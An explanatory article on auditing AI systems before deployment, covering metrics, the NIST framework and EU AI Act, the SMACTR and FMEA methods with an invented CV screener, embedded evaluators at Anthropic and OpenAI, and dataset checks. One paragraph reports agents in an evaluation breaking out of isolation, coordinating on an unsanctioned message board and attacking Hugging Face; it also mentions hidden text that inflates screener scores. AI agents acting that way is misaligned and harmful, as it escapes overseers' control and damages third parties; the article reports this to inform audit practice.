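# Responsible-AI audits before deployment: checking the data and testing for failure

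## What a responsible-AI audit is and which rules call for one

A responsible-AI audit is a documented check of an AI system, its data and its development against standards stated in advance, usually for fairness, safety, privacy and reliability. Companies and public bodies commission or conduct these audits for systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers, read medical images or moderate social media posts. When an audit takes place before deployment, the developer can still repair the system, narrow its use or abandon it.

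Outsiders carried out some of the best-known audits of algorithms after the algorithms were already in use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people arrested in the United States will reoffend. Its reporters compared the predictions with what happened over two years and reported racial bias. Australia's competition regulator inspected the ranking algorithm of Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, and found that it favoured hotels paying Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Both cases appear in *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together.

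### How an audit differs from a benchmark, an impact assessment and a certificate

Published definitions of an AI audit agree on most points. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit similarly, and uses "assessment" for any effort, however informal, to find out a system's properties. *Impact Matters!* (2026) adds a purpose, which is to hold somebody accountable for what the audit finds. It also allows audits from inside the organisation that deploys the system, which is in tension with the requirement that audits be independent.

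*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) restricts "audit" to tests of the technology and prefers "assurance" for tests of technology and process together, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact. Whatever it is called, a check before release needs to cover both, because many faults begin with how a team collected its data or defined its goal, and tests of the finished software can miss them.

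Setting standards first matters more than the choice of word, because otherwise a team can look at its results and then decide that they are good enough. After talking to auditors, companies and academics, the DRCF concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, and running one is an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the assessment that auditors run on the model during the audit. An auditor can't tell from the score alone whether the test cases resemble those the system will handle, whether the developer had already trained on them, or what score counts as a pass.

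An impact assessment predicts who a system could harm and how badly, often before there is much to test. The DRCF recommends impact and risk assessments for harms that testing cannot reveal, such as those from an algorithm that adapts to the people and other algorithms around it, because no isolated test environment reproduces their reactions. An impact assessment is also a sensible first step in an audit, because the auditor can use it to decide what to examine.

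An audit can result in certification, in which an approved auditor attests that a system meets a given standard. Certification can quickly become outdated because some developers retrain their models every week or even every day, and the DRCF points out that earlier performance figures may not hold after retraining. A certificate also covers only the use that the auditor examined.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares AI audits with aviation audits of how an aircraft's systems work together. The aviation audits use independent external auditors and a traceable process that follows a recognised standard. Their evidence must also match the level of the requirement, so a claim about the whole system needs a test of the whole system. The paper then reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model alone. Only 44.8% used the term "auditor",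 mostly without specifying the auditor's position or qualifications, and 65.5% proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one. On this evidence, AI auditing was still largely at the proposal stage, though the database search ended in November 2024 and more recent practice may be better.

### What the audit covers

Suppose that a company has built a CV screener, software that reads job applications and flags some of them for interview. (The company, the screener and all figures for it are invented.) An audit would cover:

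- the screener's purpose, including which jobs and countries it is for, what "suitable" means, and whether software should be making this selection at all;
- the data: where the past applications came from, who labelled them, and which kinds of applicant are scarce;
- the model's behaviour, meaning how often it errs, for whom, and on what sort of application;
- security, for example whether applicants can raise their own scores with text hidden in the file;
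- human oversight, since a recruiter who accepts every recommendation is no safeguard;
- documentation complete enough for someone else to repeat the tests and see who approved what.

No single method covers all of this. The DRCF distinguishes governance audits, which check policies and records, from empirical audits, which study inputs and outputs, and technical audits, which examine the data, source code and training method. An empirical audit of the invented screener could show that it rejects too many applicants who have taken a career break, but it would not normally show why. To find the cause, the auditor needs the training data and perhaps the code. A governance audit would check whether recruiters had instructions to catch such mistakes.

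In practice, most responsible-AI measures target the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues that puts the share at over 57%, with only 3% targeting the full system. Davis and colleagues also criticise an audit of AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, because it measured only model-level quantities such as sensitivity. A classifier can score well on stored photographs and still fail in a clinic where the photographs are worse or the doctors misread its output.

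### The standard metrics, and how an average misleads

Standard metrics are summary scores on held-out test data, which are cases the developer kept out of training. For a yes-or-no decision, most of these metrics come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts the four possible outcomes. Suppose the invented company tests its screener on 1,000 past applications, and experienced recruiters have judged 50 of the applicants suitable. The screener flags 116 applicants, including 40 of those 50.

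| | Suitable (50) | Not suitable (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 76 false positives |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 874 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (40 + 874) / 1,000, or 91.4%. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the screener flags: 40 / 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it flags: 76 / 950, or 8%.

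A program that flags nobody would be right about all 950 unsuitable applicants and wrong about all 50 suitable ones. Its accuracy would be 95%, which is 3.6 percentage points higher than the real screener's, yet it would be useless because its sensitivity is zero. Accuracy gives every case the same weight, so when true cases make up 5% of the total, it depends mostly on the other 95%. The same problem occurs with rare diseases and fraud. Sensitivity and the false positive rate need to be read together, because this program would also have the best possible false positive rate, 0%.

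The false positive rate can also mislead, because a rate that sounds low can still produce many errors. At 8%, the screener wrongly passes 76 of the 950 unsuitable applicants, nearly twice the number of suitable applicants it found, so about two in three of the people it sends to interview are unsuitable.

All of these figures depend on a threshold. Most models of this kind produce a score, and somebody decides how high the score must be before the system flags the case. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases and lets in more false positives. A plot of sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under that curve is the AUC. It has a simpler reading as a probability. If $s_+$ is the score of a randomly chosen true case and $s_-$ the score of a randomly chosen case that is not one, then

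$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

If three suitable applicants score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four unsuitable ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are 12 pairs of one suitable and one unsuitable applicant. The applicant with 0.9 outscores all four unsuitable ones, the applicant with 0.6 outscores three, and the applicant with 0.4 outscores two. The suitable applicant has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking about 0.5. A program that gives everybody the same score is useless and also gets 0.5, though its accuracy can be high.

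AUC also has weaknesses. It includes thresholds that nobody would use, and it is still an average, though over pairs instead of single cases. Any of these averages can hide a group that the system treats badly. Suppose that 10 of the 50 suitable applicants have a career break, and that the screener flags 2 of them along with 38 of the other 40. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 20% for people with a career break and 95% for everyone else. In *Measure*, part of its guidance on AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that classical measures "average across test cases" and that measurements focused on "pockets of failures" with potentially significant costs can make risk management more reliable.

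### The voluntary frameworks: NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

Some rules explicitly require an audit, as New York City's law on AI hiring tools does. The most widely used frameworks are broader and set out how an organisation should manage AI risk or what a system must achieve. An auditor turns these requirements into tests.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any sector or use. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. Teams then *map* a particular system's context and risks, *measure* those risks, and *manage* them by deciding which to treat and how.

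The measuring function comes closest to an audit, and NIST's accompanying playbook breaks it down into suggested actions. Teams should define acceptable limits for the system's performance, explain in writing why they chose their metrics, and list those they considered but did not use. A developer who followed this advice, and who calculated sensitivity but reported only accuracy, would have to document that choice. Teams should also justify in writing any risk they leave unmeasured. The playbook also recommends breaking down results by characteristics such as race, age and gender, and involving experts who did not build the system.

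NIST leaves each organisation to set the limits according to its own tolerance for risk, so two companies could both follow the NIST framework and accept very different error rates.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers version 1.0, from January 2023, and lists it as under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In April 2026 NIST released only a concept note for a supplementary profile on critical infrastructure. The playbook will change only after the framework does, and it is unclear whether its advice on separating results by race and gender will stay unchanged. An organisation that adopts the framework as its audit standard should record which version it means.

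ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It is also voluntary. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, on the reference site ai-era, calls it "the certifiable complement" to NIST's framework, because an outside body can certify that an organisation meets the ISO/IEC standard. The certificate covers how the organisation works, so for the invented company it would be decent evidence that somebody is responsible for the screener and reviews its risks. It would be no evidence that the screener's sensitivity is acceptable, so the auditor would still have to test the screener.

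### The EU AI Act: binding duties with open terms

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone system can be high-risk because of the field it is used in. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. A CV screener falls under employment. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

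Article 10 of the Act deals with data, and an auditor can use much of it as a checklist. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) must attend to the origin of their data, to labelling and cleaning, to the assumptions about what the data measure, and to gaps and possible biases. The data must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative" of the people it will deal with, though the article does not specify how representative is sufficient. Providers must also keep out errors and gaps, though only "to the best extent possible". That qualification is important because few large datasets could ever be free of errors. The Commission's own summary of the article, which has no legal force, leaves it out and refers simply to error-free datasets. Data must also suit the setting where the system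 will operate, so the invented company could not assume that applications from one country will do for another.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity, that data protection law restricts. A new Article 4a allows providers to process this information as an exception, where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must secure the information, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

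According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. Adversarial testing is relevant to this last requirement. The article sets no minimum score, but it directs the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

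That leaves providers a lot of discretion. The Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, according to aai-institute's guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on the last two. For example, the maker of the program that flags nobody could truthfully declare an accuracy of 95%. A regulator could reply that sensitivity is the relevant metric for a screener, and would probably be right, but the article gives no list of metrics to settle the dispute.

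The Act also offers little guidance on where in a system audits should take place, who should take part and which qualities they should evaluate, according to Davis and colleagues. Providers of most stand-alone systems do the checking themselves. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, indicate that outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems among the stand-alone ones. The maker of a CV screener can therefore declare its own product compliant, and an independent audit would go beyond what the Act requires.

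The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk duties. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026), and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date of 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act relies on such standards to define words like "appropriate", so under earlier enforcement companies would have had to guess what those words required.

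Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as are further units of the same type and model. If the invented company launches its screener in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it can keep selling the screener to private employers without meeting Articles 10 and 15. If it launches in January 2028, both articles apply from the first day. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems were already on the market when the duties began.

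## Deciding what to audit, who does it and which failures to look for

Laws and frameworks leave much of an audit's design open, so auditors need a way to decide what to examine before they test anything. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed SMACTR, a procedure for audits that a company's own staff conduct before launch. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. At each stage, the auditors or the product team write documents, called artifacts, which together make up the audit report.

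Raji and colleagues follow two invented projects through the stages. Both belong to Company X, a consultancy that builds AI for clients and has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client runs photo booths and wants a smile detector to trigger the camera. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

### The five stages of SMACTR

During scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm, but hardly examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers the likely effects on people's lives and how severe they could be. Harm from the smile detector is mostly limited to inconvenience and excluded or dissatisfied customers, while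 harm from the screening tool could include a death or the separation of a family. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups among the reviewers, because developers may be unaware of their own assumptions.

In the mapping stage, the auditors list the people involved, map the development process and write an overview of how the system is engineered. They also review the existing design records and report on interviews with staff. The interviews can reveal decisions that metrics don't show, such as whether to tolerate more false positives or more false negatives. With the screening tool, false positives overwhelm staff and can break up families that might have recovered, while a false negative can leave a child injured or dead. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these harms, because measuring the error rates more precisely won't settle it. The smile detector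 has low stakes, but it is more likely to fail autistic people and people from cultures where smiling is more formal, so the booth excludes them by design.

During artifact collection, the auditors produce a checklist of the documents that should exist and confirm that they have them. These include datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe models. The smile detector's model card lists treating a smile as proof that somebody is happy as a possible misuse. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or make the product team do so retroactively. That is better than having no record, though people who write down their reasons a year later may remember them as better than they were. Raji and colleagues also warn that yes-or-no questions turn a checklist into box-ticking. A team that hasn't assessed the risks will find it harder to answer "Describe how you assessed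 the risks" than "Did you assess the risks?"

Auditors do most of their hands-on work in the testing stage, which produces the results of adversarial testing and a chart that rates each risk as high, mid or low by likelihood and severity. For the screening tool, they try a range of user profiles and check whether the model has learned to associate risk with race or social class. Both projects also raise privacy concerns, because one uses data about children and the other uses faces.

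At the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations from scoping. They finish the risk analysis and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix what they can. They also compile a summary report and a design history file, from which somebody else could reconstruct the main decisions. Company X could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off until a customer opts in, and then go ahead. The child-abuse project might stall or end at this stage.

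Raji and colleagues describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is a problem for software teams that change their product every week. SMACTR also has no pass mark. Raji and colleagues leave it to others to establish how much worse a classifier can perform for one group and still be acceptable. Both projects are invented, so they show how to do the audit but don't provide evidence that it catches more failures than a simpler check would.

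### Failure modes and effects analysis

Teams using SMACTR choose tests with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a safety engineering method common in aerospace, chemical engineering and medical devices. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it on ethical risks in large-scale AI products. A team first lists the ways a system could fail, with the cause and effect of each, drawing on published problems with similar systems, technical documents and interviews with the product's designers.

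The team then gives each failure three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity ($S$) is how bad the effect would be, and likelihood ($L$) is how often the failure would happen. The detection rating ($D$) is easy to misread, because it goes up as detection gets harder: 10 means that nobody would notice the failure before it did harm. In the traditional version, the team multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number,

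$$\text{RPN} = S \times L \times D$$

which runs from 1 to 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first.

The invented CV screener, for example, is a language model that scores applicants for a client firm's warehouse and finance jobs. It was trained on 12,000 past applications and recruiters' decisions on them, and it will score about 50,000 CVs a year. At that volume, even small error rates affect many people. If the results from the earlier test on 1,000 applications hold, the screener will miss 500 suitable applicants a year, 400 of whom will have taken a career break.

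A first failure list for the screener might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies bad decisions by past recruiters | 8 | 6 | 9 | 432 |
| A name or address that suggests ethnicity or sex lowers the score | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Recruiters follow the score without reading the CV | 7 | 6 | 6 | 252 |
| The model rejects suitable people who have taken a career break | 8 | 9 | 3 | 216 |
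| Finance scores are unreliable because the model saw too few finance applications | 6 | 6 | 4 | 144 |
| Hidden text in the file raises the score | 4 | 7 | 5 | 140 |
| Applicants' personal data reach people with no right to see them | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| The software misreads scanned or two-column CVs | 6 | 5 | 3 | 90 |

The severity ratings measure harm to applicants. A firm that rated harm to itself would probably rate hidden text higher and career breaks lower, since it never meets the good candidates it turned away. Career breaks get a 9 for likelihood because the earlier test found the problem, and only a 3 for detection because anyone who calculates sensitivity separately for that group will see it. Copied decisions get a 9 for detection because the test cases also contain past recruiters' decisions. If those recruiters were wrong about an applicant, the test marks a model's identical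 mistake as correct.

The product can mislead because the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplication treats it that way. In the table, hidden text (140) ranks above exposed personal data (126). If the team had numbered its severity levels differently, keeping their order but using 12 in place of 9, exposed data would score 12 × 2 × 7 = 168 and rank above hidden text, although neither failure would have changed. The product can also give a rare catastrophe the same score as a common nuisance, because 10 × 1 × 6 and 2 × 5 × 6 both equal 60.

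Multiplication is fine when the numbers are real quantities. If 2,500 suitable people apply each year, the screener misses 20% of them and recruiters recover one in ten of those, then the firm loses 2,500 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 450 good applicants. But a team seldom has such figures before it has tested anything, so it uses ranks instead.

It's safer to use the ranks only for ordering. The invented company could treat a severity of 8 or more as high priority, 5 to 7 as mid and anything less as low, then sort by likelihood within each band. Career breaks would come first, followed by copied decisions, names and addresses, and exposed data. Recruiters who don't read the CV, finance scores and misread files would come next, and hidden text last. This is close to the high, mid and low ratings in SMACTR's risk chart, which also has no detection rating.

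The bands also have a weakness. Their cut-offs are a judgement, and a very improbable disaster will still rank above a frequent moderate harm, so the team should write down its reasons. The team can use the detection rating to decide how to look for a failure. For example, rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so the company can't rely on complaints to reveal a bias against certain names and must test for it before launch.

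Before running each test, the team should write down, next to the failure it checks for, what the test is and what result would count as failing. For career breaks, a failing result might be a gap in sensitivity of more than ten percentage points. The earlier test found a gap of 75 points, so the screener would fail.

Raji and colleagues suggest asking "what if...?" questions and studying similar products elsewhere to find failures that the team hasn't thought of. For a CV screener, it would also make sense to ask recruiters and former applicants. The team should update the list after testing. If tests show that hidden text lifts almost any CV to the top, for example, a severity of 4 will look too low.

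### One model, a whole system or a team of models

Three of the eight failures on the list lie outside the language model, so an audit of the model alone would miss them. A recruiter who doesn't read CVs, a file converter that drops a column and a badly secured database could all do harm even if the model were perfect.

According to Davis and colleagues, this sort of failure can start between components, between a system and its surroundings, or between several systems. They give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example from outside AI. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

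Another of their examples is closer to the CV screener. Belo, an Argentinian financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts, and its only recourse was an online form. A company that builds its product on another company's model risks losing access to it, and testing the model's answers won't reveal that risk. Auditors also have less to draw on for such products, since general-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together account for only 29.3% of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed.

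The problem gets harder when several models work together. Suppose the invented company splits the screener into three models. One extracts the work history, another scores it and a third writes a summary for the recruiter. Each is right 97% of the time. If their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chain is right only $0.97^3$, or about 91%, of the time. Over 50,000 CVs, that means about 4,400 spoiled results, compared with 1,500 for a single model. Real errors often aren't independent, which can make matters worse. If the extracting model loses a date, the scoring model may infer a career break that never happened, and it handles career breaks badly. Testing each model separately would miss this, so the auditor has to run CVs through the whole chain.

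Models that act on their own can also influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed how they behaved together.

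*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives another reason why the usual tests could not have caught the incident. Outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but this failure arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use.

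For risks of this kind, it may make more sense to audit companies than single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is imminent.

Failures are harder to trace in larger units, because a test of a whole system can show that it fails without showing which part caused the failure. The practical approach is to judge the whole system and test its parts to find causes. For the invented screener, the system would consist of the file converter, the model, the threshold and the recruiter's screen, with a recruiter using it. The auditor would examine warehouse and finance jobs separately.

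### Internal and external auditors

An audit that wide requires access to much that companies prefer to keep private. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by what they can usually see. Internal teams have white-box access, so they can inspect the training data, the code and the inside of the model. Outside auditors whom the company trusts have grey-box access, which covers documents and tests under controlled conditions. Regulators have something between white-box and grey-box access. Independent researchers and ordinary users have black-box access, so they can only give the system an input and look at the output, although users run into problems that no tester imagined.

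A researcher with black-box access to the invented screener could submit the same CV with and without a career break and show that the break lowers the score. A rejected applicant would see one rejection and have nothing to compare it with.

Internal auditors have the best access, but they also work for the company whose product they are judging. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes objectivity difficult and that an internal audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. Commercial pressure makes objectivity harder still. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which companies have strong incentives to release systems quickly, and an internal auditor who wants another month of testing is asking colleagues to miss a deadline. A company that designs and grades its own tests can also tune its product to pass them. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which tuned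 its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, as a warning about benchmarks.

Hiring an outside firm makes an audit more independent, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. To judge an audit's independence, a reader needs to know who paid for it, who chose the individual auditors, who decided what they could see, and who could change or stop the report.

Internal and external audits also work well together. Raji and colleagues point out that internal auditors produce records that outsiders can check later. For the screener, the company's own staff could draw up the failure list and run most of the tests. An outside auditor with access to the same data could then add to the list and repeat the high-priority tests.

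### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading AI developers let outside evaluators work on their premises, to try to combine insider access with independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but that outsiders can examine this material and publish their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

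METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

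METR's earlier formal terms were weaker. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

Deeper access led to much heavier redaction. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

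Deep access doesn't seem to have made METR reluctant to disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same exercise, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. That is valuable to readers, but they can't check all the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

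OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In an audit before deployment, a delay can do as much damage as a redaction, because findings that appear after launch come too late for anyone outside the company to object.

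The terms differ between assessors, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own unusually clearly. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what further access it requested and what it got, and can disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions.

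The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Apollo Research has argued that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, so the public will not see Transluce's results for the models where that concern is greatest. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the complete findings.

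Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's team can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

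Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to evaluators in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

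OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are good choices. He is more doubtful about Goodfire's role because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and he compares it to contract work.

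The right to disclose redactions is probably the most important of these terms for readers. Companies will always have some secrets they can reasonably protect, and without that right, outsiders couldn't tell a report with a few harmless cuts from one whose main evidence had been removed.

An evaluator with access and publication rights still needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready. Companies don't make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. The invented CV screener is much easier to audit. If the company claims that the screener's sensitivity for people with career breaks is within ten points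 of its sensitivity for everyone else, an outside auditor with the data can check whether that is true.

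## Checking where the data came from and what is in it

In a data audit, the auditor first lists every source, reads the licences and the terms on which people supplied their information, and compares the written description of the dataset with the files themselves. The auditor then searches the files for personal data, illegal content and stolen passwords or access keys, and compares the people in the data with the people the system will be used to assess. The auditor tests separately for wrong labels and for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the dataset but may not hold in real use.

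### Sources, licences and consent

The 12,000 applications used to train the invented CV screener all came from the client firm. The auditor would still ask which recruitment system exported them, which years they cover, and what the export left out. An export of completed applications, for instance, omits people who started the form but didn't finish it. The auditor would also read the privacy notice that applicants saw. If the firm told them only that it would use their CVs to fill a vacancy, training software is a new purpose, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts uses that are incompatible with the original purpose.

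Data collected from the web are much harder to trace. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that developers use to train image models. Its curators intended it for academic research but released it under a licence that allows commercial use. The licence covers only the table of links and captions. Other people hold the rights to the images, so an auditor cannot tell from the licence alone whether a company may use them.

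It is just as unclear whether people consented to the use of their personal data. The GDPR protects personal data even on a public website, while privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt some publicly available information. Hong and colleagues found résumés in the CommonPool dataset, and most of those they could date were online before 2022. Job seekers presumably posted them, and could hardly have agreed to their use in training image generators that did not yet exist. People can ask for their data to be removed, but only if they know it is in the dataset.

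Websites can use a robots.txt file to refuse automated collection. But CommonPool relies on copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, before many sites added refusals aimed at AI developers. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of the dataset in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, 19% of them because the site denied access. The captions and links for those images remain in the dataset.

Dead links also mean that two people who download the same dataset a year apart get different images. An auditor should therefore examine the copy that the developer trained on, and record its date and a digital fingerprint of each file.

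### Datasheets and model cards

In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset explain why they created it, where the records came from, what they removed, which uses they consider suitable and who maintains it. A model card covers a trained model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data and the results, preferably reported separately for each group. When the auditor and the team have to write a missing datasheet, the audit's first findings are usually the questions nobody can answer.

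A datasheet is only a set of claims until somebody checks it. For the screener, some of the checks might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Entry in the datasheet | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|
| 12,000 applications from 2021 to 2025 | Count the files and compare their dates with the client's own records |
| Names and contact details removed | Search every file by program, then read a random sample |
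| Applicants agreed to this use | Read the notice that each year's applicants saw |
| All of the client's sites included | Compare applications per site with the number each site received |

Even an accurate datasheet may not change what people do. CommonPool's curators correctly wrote in theirs that sensitive data were "highly likely" to be present, but did not say how much or what kind. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. The makers of LAION-5B, an earlier, similar dataset, advised against using it in deployed systems without carefully investigating the resulting models. The popular image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it anyway.

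Model cards have the same limitation. If the screener's card reports a sensitivity of 80%, a reader can't tell whether anybody measured it.

### What a clean sample proves

Auditors often read a random sample of the data and find nothing wrong. How much this proves depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. If a share $p$ of all items has a problem, the chance that $n$ random items are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

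$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

If $n$ random items show no problem, the true rate $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$.

If the auditor reads 300 of the screener's 12,000 applications and finds no bank details, the share that contain them is below about 1%. That could still be as many as 120 applications.

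The rule assumes that the auditor draws the items at random and recognises every problem. If the auditor notices only 80% of the bank details, checking 300 applications is equivalent to checking 240 perfectly, and the limit rises to 1.25%, or 150 applications. The rule doesn't apply if somebody picked the sample because it looked typical or suspicious.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

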